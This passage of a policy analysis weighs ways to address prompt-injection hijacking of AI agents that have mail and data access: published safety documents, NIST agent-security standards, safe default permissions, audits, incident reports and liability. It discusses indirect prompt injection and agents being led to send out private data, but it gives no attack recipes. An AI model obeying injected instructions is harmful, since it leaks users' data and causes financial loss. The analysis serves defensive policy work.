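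This is a strong case against making ordinary connectors a framework category, but a much weaker one against a separate document that the head of product security signs. That document wouldn't use the advisory group's time or change what "adequate" means for a biological risk. The threat could also grow. Anthropic expects attacks on agents to become more profitable as companies give the agents more access, and it sees the present calm as a chance to improve security before that happens.

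A narrow framework also leaves a gap if the developer doesn't publish injection results elsewhere. For example, Google gave no injection rate for Gemini 3, and VentureBeat found that the tests in Google's separate framework report didn't cover injection either.

### Could NIST set a separate standard?

A standard for agent security could give developers a common test without involving the frontier frameworks. NIST has been working towards parts of one since at least January 2025, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described early experiments on agent hijacking. NIST concluded that testers need shared evaluation methods and have to adapt their attacks.

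In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure agents and said the answers might inform its measurement methods and technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). The next month it began a wider programme to develop standards for agents' security, identity and ability to work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

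More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments. Wallsten and Lam found broad agreement that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat and that training the model to resist it wasn't enough. Several commenters wanted at least one control outside the model that hostile text can't change. Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing security standards instead of creating a new system. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asked for research on resistance to injection and for repeatable ways to measure it.

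NIST has since published several pieces of guidance, some of which use "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order in September 2026. CAISI also appears to have a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These are the most relevant results so far:

- **Security controls.** NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to different uses of AI. In October 2026, more than a year after the first concept paper, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the versions for agents as proposed. The only outline available was for predictive AI.
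- **Identity and permissions.** Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, sets out ten principles. They include giving agents minimal, temporary access and separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current technology can't fully meet all ten, and a practical guide is still to come.
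- **Vocabulary.** Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft from November, defines terms for attacks on AI and ways to reduce them, as a basis for later standards.

The *Key Practices* come closest to a pre-launch assessment. They call for structured risk assessments before training runs, evaluations and deployments, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also recommend that senior leaders allow the work to start only if they are satisfied with the level of risk, and that outside auditors assess the controls. But the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and their definition of the central type of incident excludes hijacking. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What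 about the victims?* that this guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

None of this work appears to set a passing score for mail connectors or require developers to publish a score. But Wallsten and Lam expect courts to use NIST's standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers to include them in their requirements. They also warn that a standard based on one company's design could give that company a lasting advantage. A standard for testing connectors would carry less of this risk than a standard for building them.

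### Would safe defaults be enough?

For some connectors, limiting what the assistant can do would work better. Developers could ship assistants that never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to prohibit this combination while defences against injection are still developing, and thinks it may be useful for higher-risk tasks. Such a limit protects people whether or not they read safety documents.

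The requirement would make agents less convenient to use. The Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If the agent has to request access each time, the user loses much of the benefit. Anthropic makes the same point about approvals, saying that a person who has to approve every action might as well do the task themselves.

Frequent approval requests also become less effective, because people stop reading them. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and an attacker hijacks it once in a year. The user sees about 7,300 requests, of which one is hostile. If she reads one in ten carefully, she has a 90% chance of approving the hostile one. The Forum warns that approvals people click through may create only the illusion of oversight. Developers should therefore reserve approval requests for unusual or damaging actions.

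Outsiders can check a product's default settings, but they may not be able to tell whether software enforces a limit or the model has only learned to follow it. Users can also change many defaults. A user who lets the assistant send mail freely restores the dangerous combination, which makes a document about that setting useful again.

Under the trigger proposed earlier, developers that permanently left out one of the three conditions wouldn't need to write a document. That would give them a reason to choose the safer design when the extra feature isn't worth the work of writing one.

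### Audits, incident reports and liability

**Independent audits** address the obvious weakness of developers reporting on themselves. An auditor can read the attacks that the public shouldn't see, repeat some of them and check that the product matches the developer's description. But without a common test, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same connector. Users would also learn very little about the remaining dangers from a certificate that said only "passed".

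**Mandatory incident reports** would supply evidence that nobody outside the companies has now, including how often real attacks succeed and what victims lose. The three agencies ask developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the government, and to share details with the public early where appropriate. Requiring similar reports about hijacked agents could show whether test scores predict real thefts. The reports wouldn't protect the first victims, and developers can't report a theft that nobody notices.

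**Liability for losses** would let developers choose their own safeguards and make them pay when those safeguards failed. In principle, a company would then spend about as much on prevention as the harm justified, but victims would have to discover the theft and prove how it happened. Under the earlier guess of 6 million hijacked accounts and a loss of $100 each, the total loss would be $600 million, but the developer would pay only $6 million if one victim in a hundred could prove the cause. Liability also works poorly for harms that money can't undo, such as a stalker finding a victim's address.

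The table compares the options.

| Measure | Who must act? | Do they act before launch? | Can outsiders check? | Could it replace a published document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety document | The assistant's developer | Yes | Partly, since some attacks stay private | – |
| NIST standard | Nobody, while it is voluntary | Yes, if the developer follows it | Only if someone publishes the results | Yes, if it became compulsory and required published results |
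| Safe default permissions | The developer | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if they permanently remove part of the dangerous combination |
| Independent audit | The developer and an auditor | Only if the rule requires it | The auditor can; the public depends on what the auditor publishes | Yes, if the auditor publishes full findings before launch |
| Mandatory incident reports | The developer, or the company using the agent | No | Regulators can, and sometimes the public | No |
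| Liability | The victim, then the developer | No, though the threat may affect the design | Partly, through court evidence | No |

A documentation duty can be combined with all five alternatives, and it would make several of them work better. Auditors would have specific claims to check, and regulators could compare a real theft with the risk the developer described. A victim could also use the document in court to show what the developer knew before launch. Developers might therefore write as little as possible, so the rule would have to specify which results they must include.
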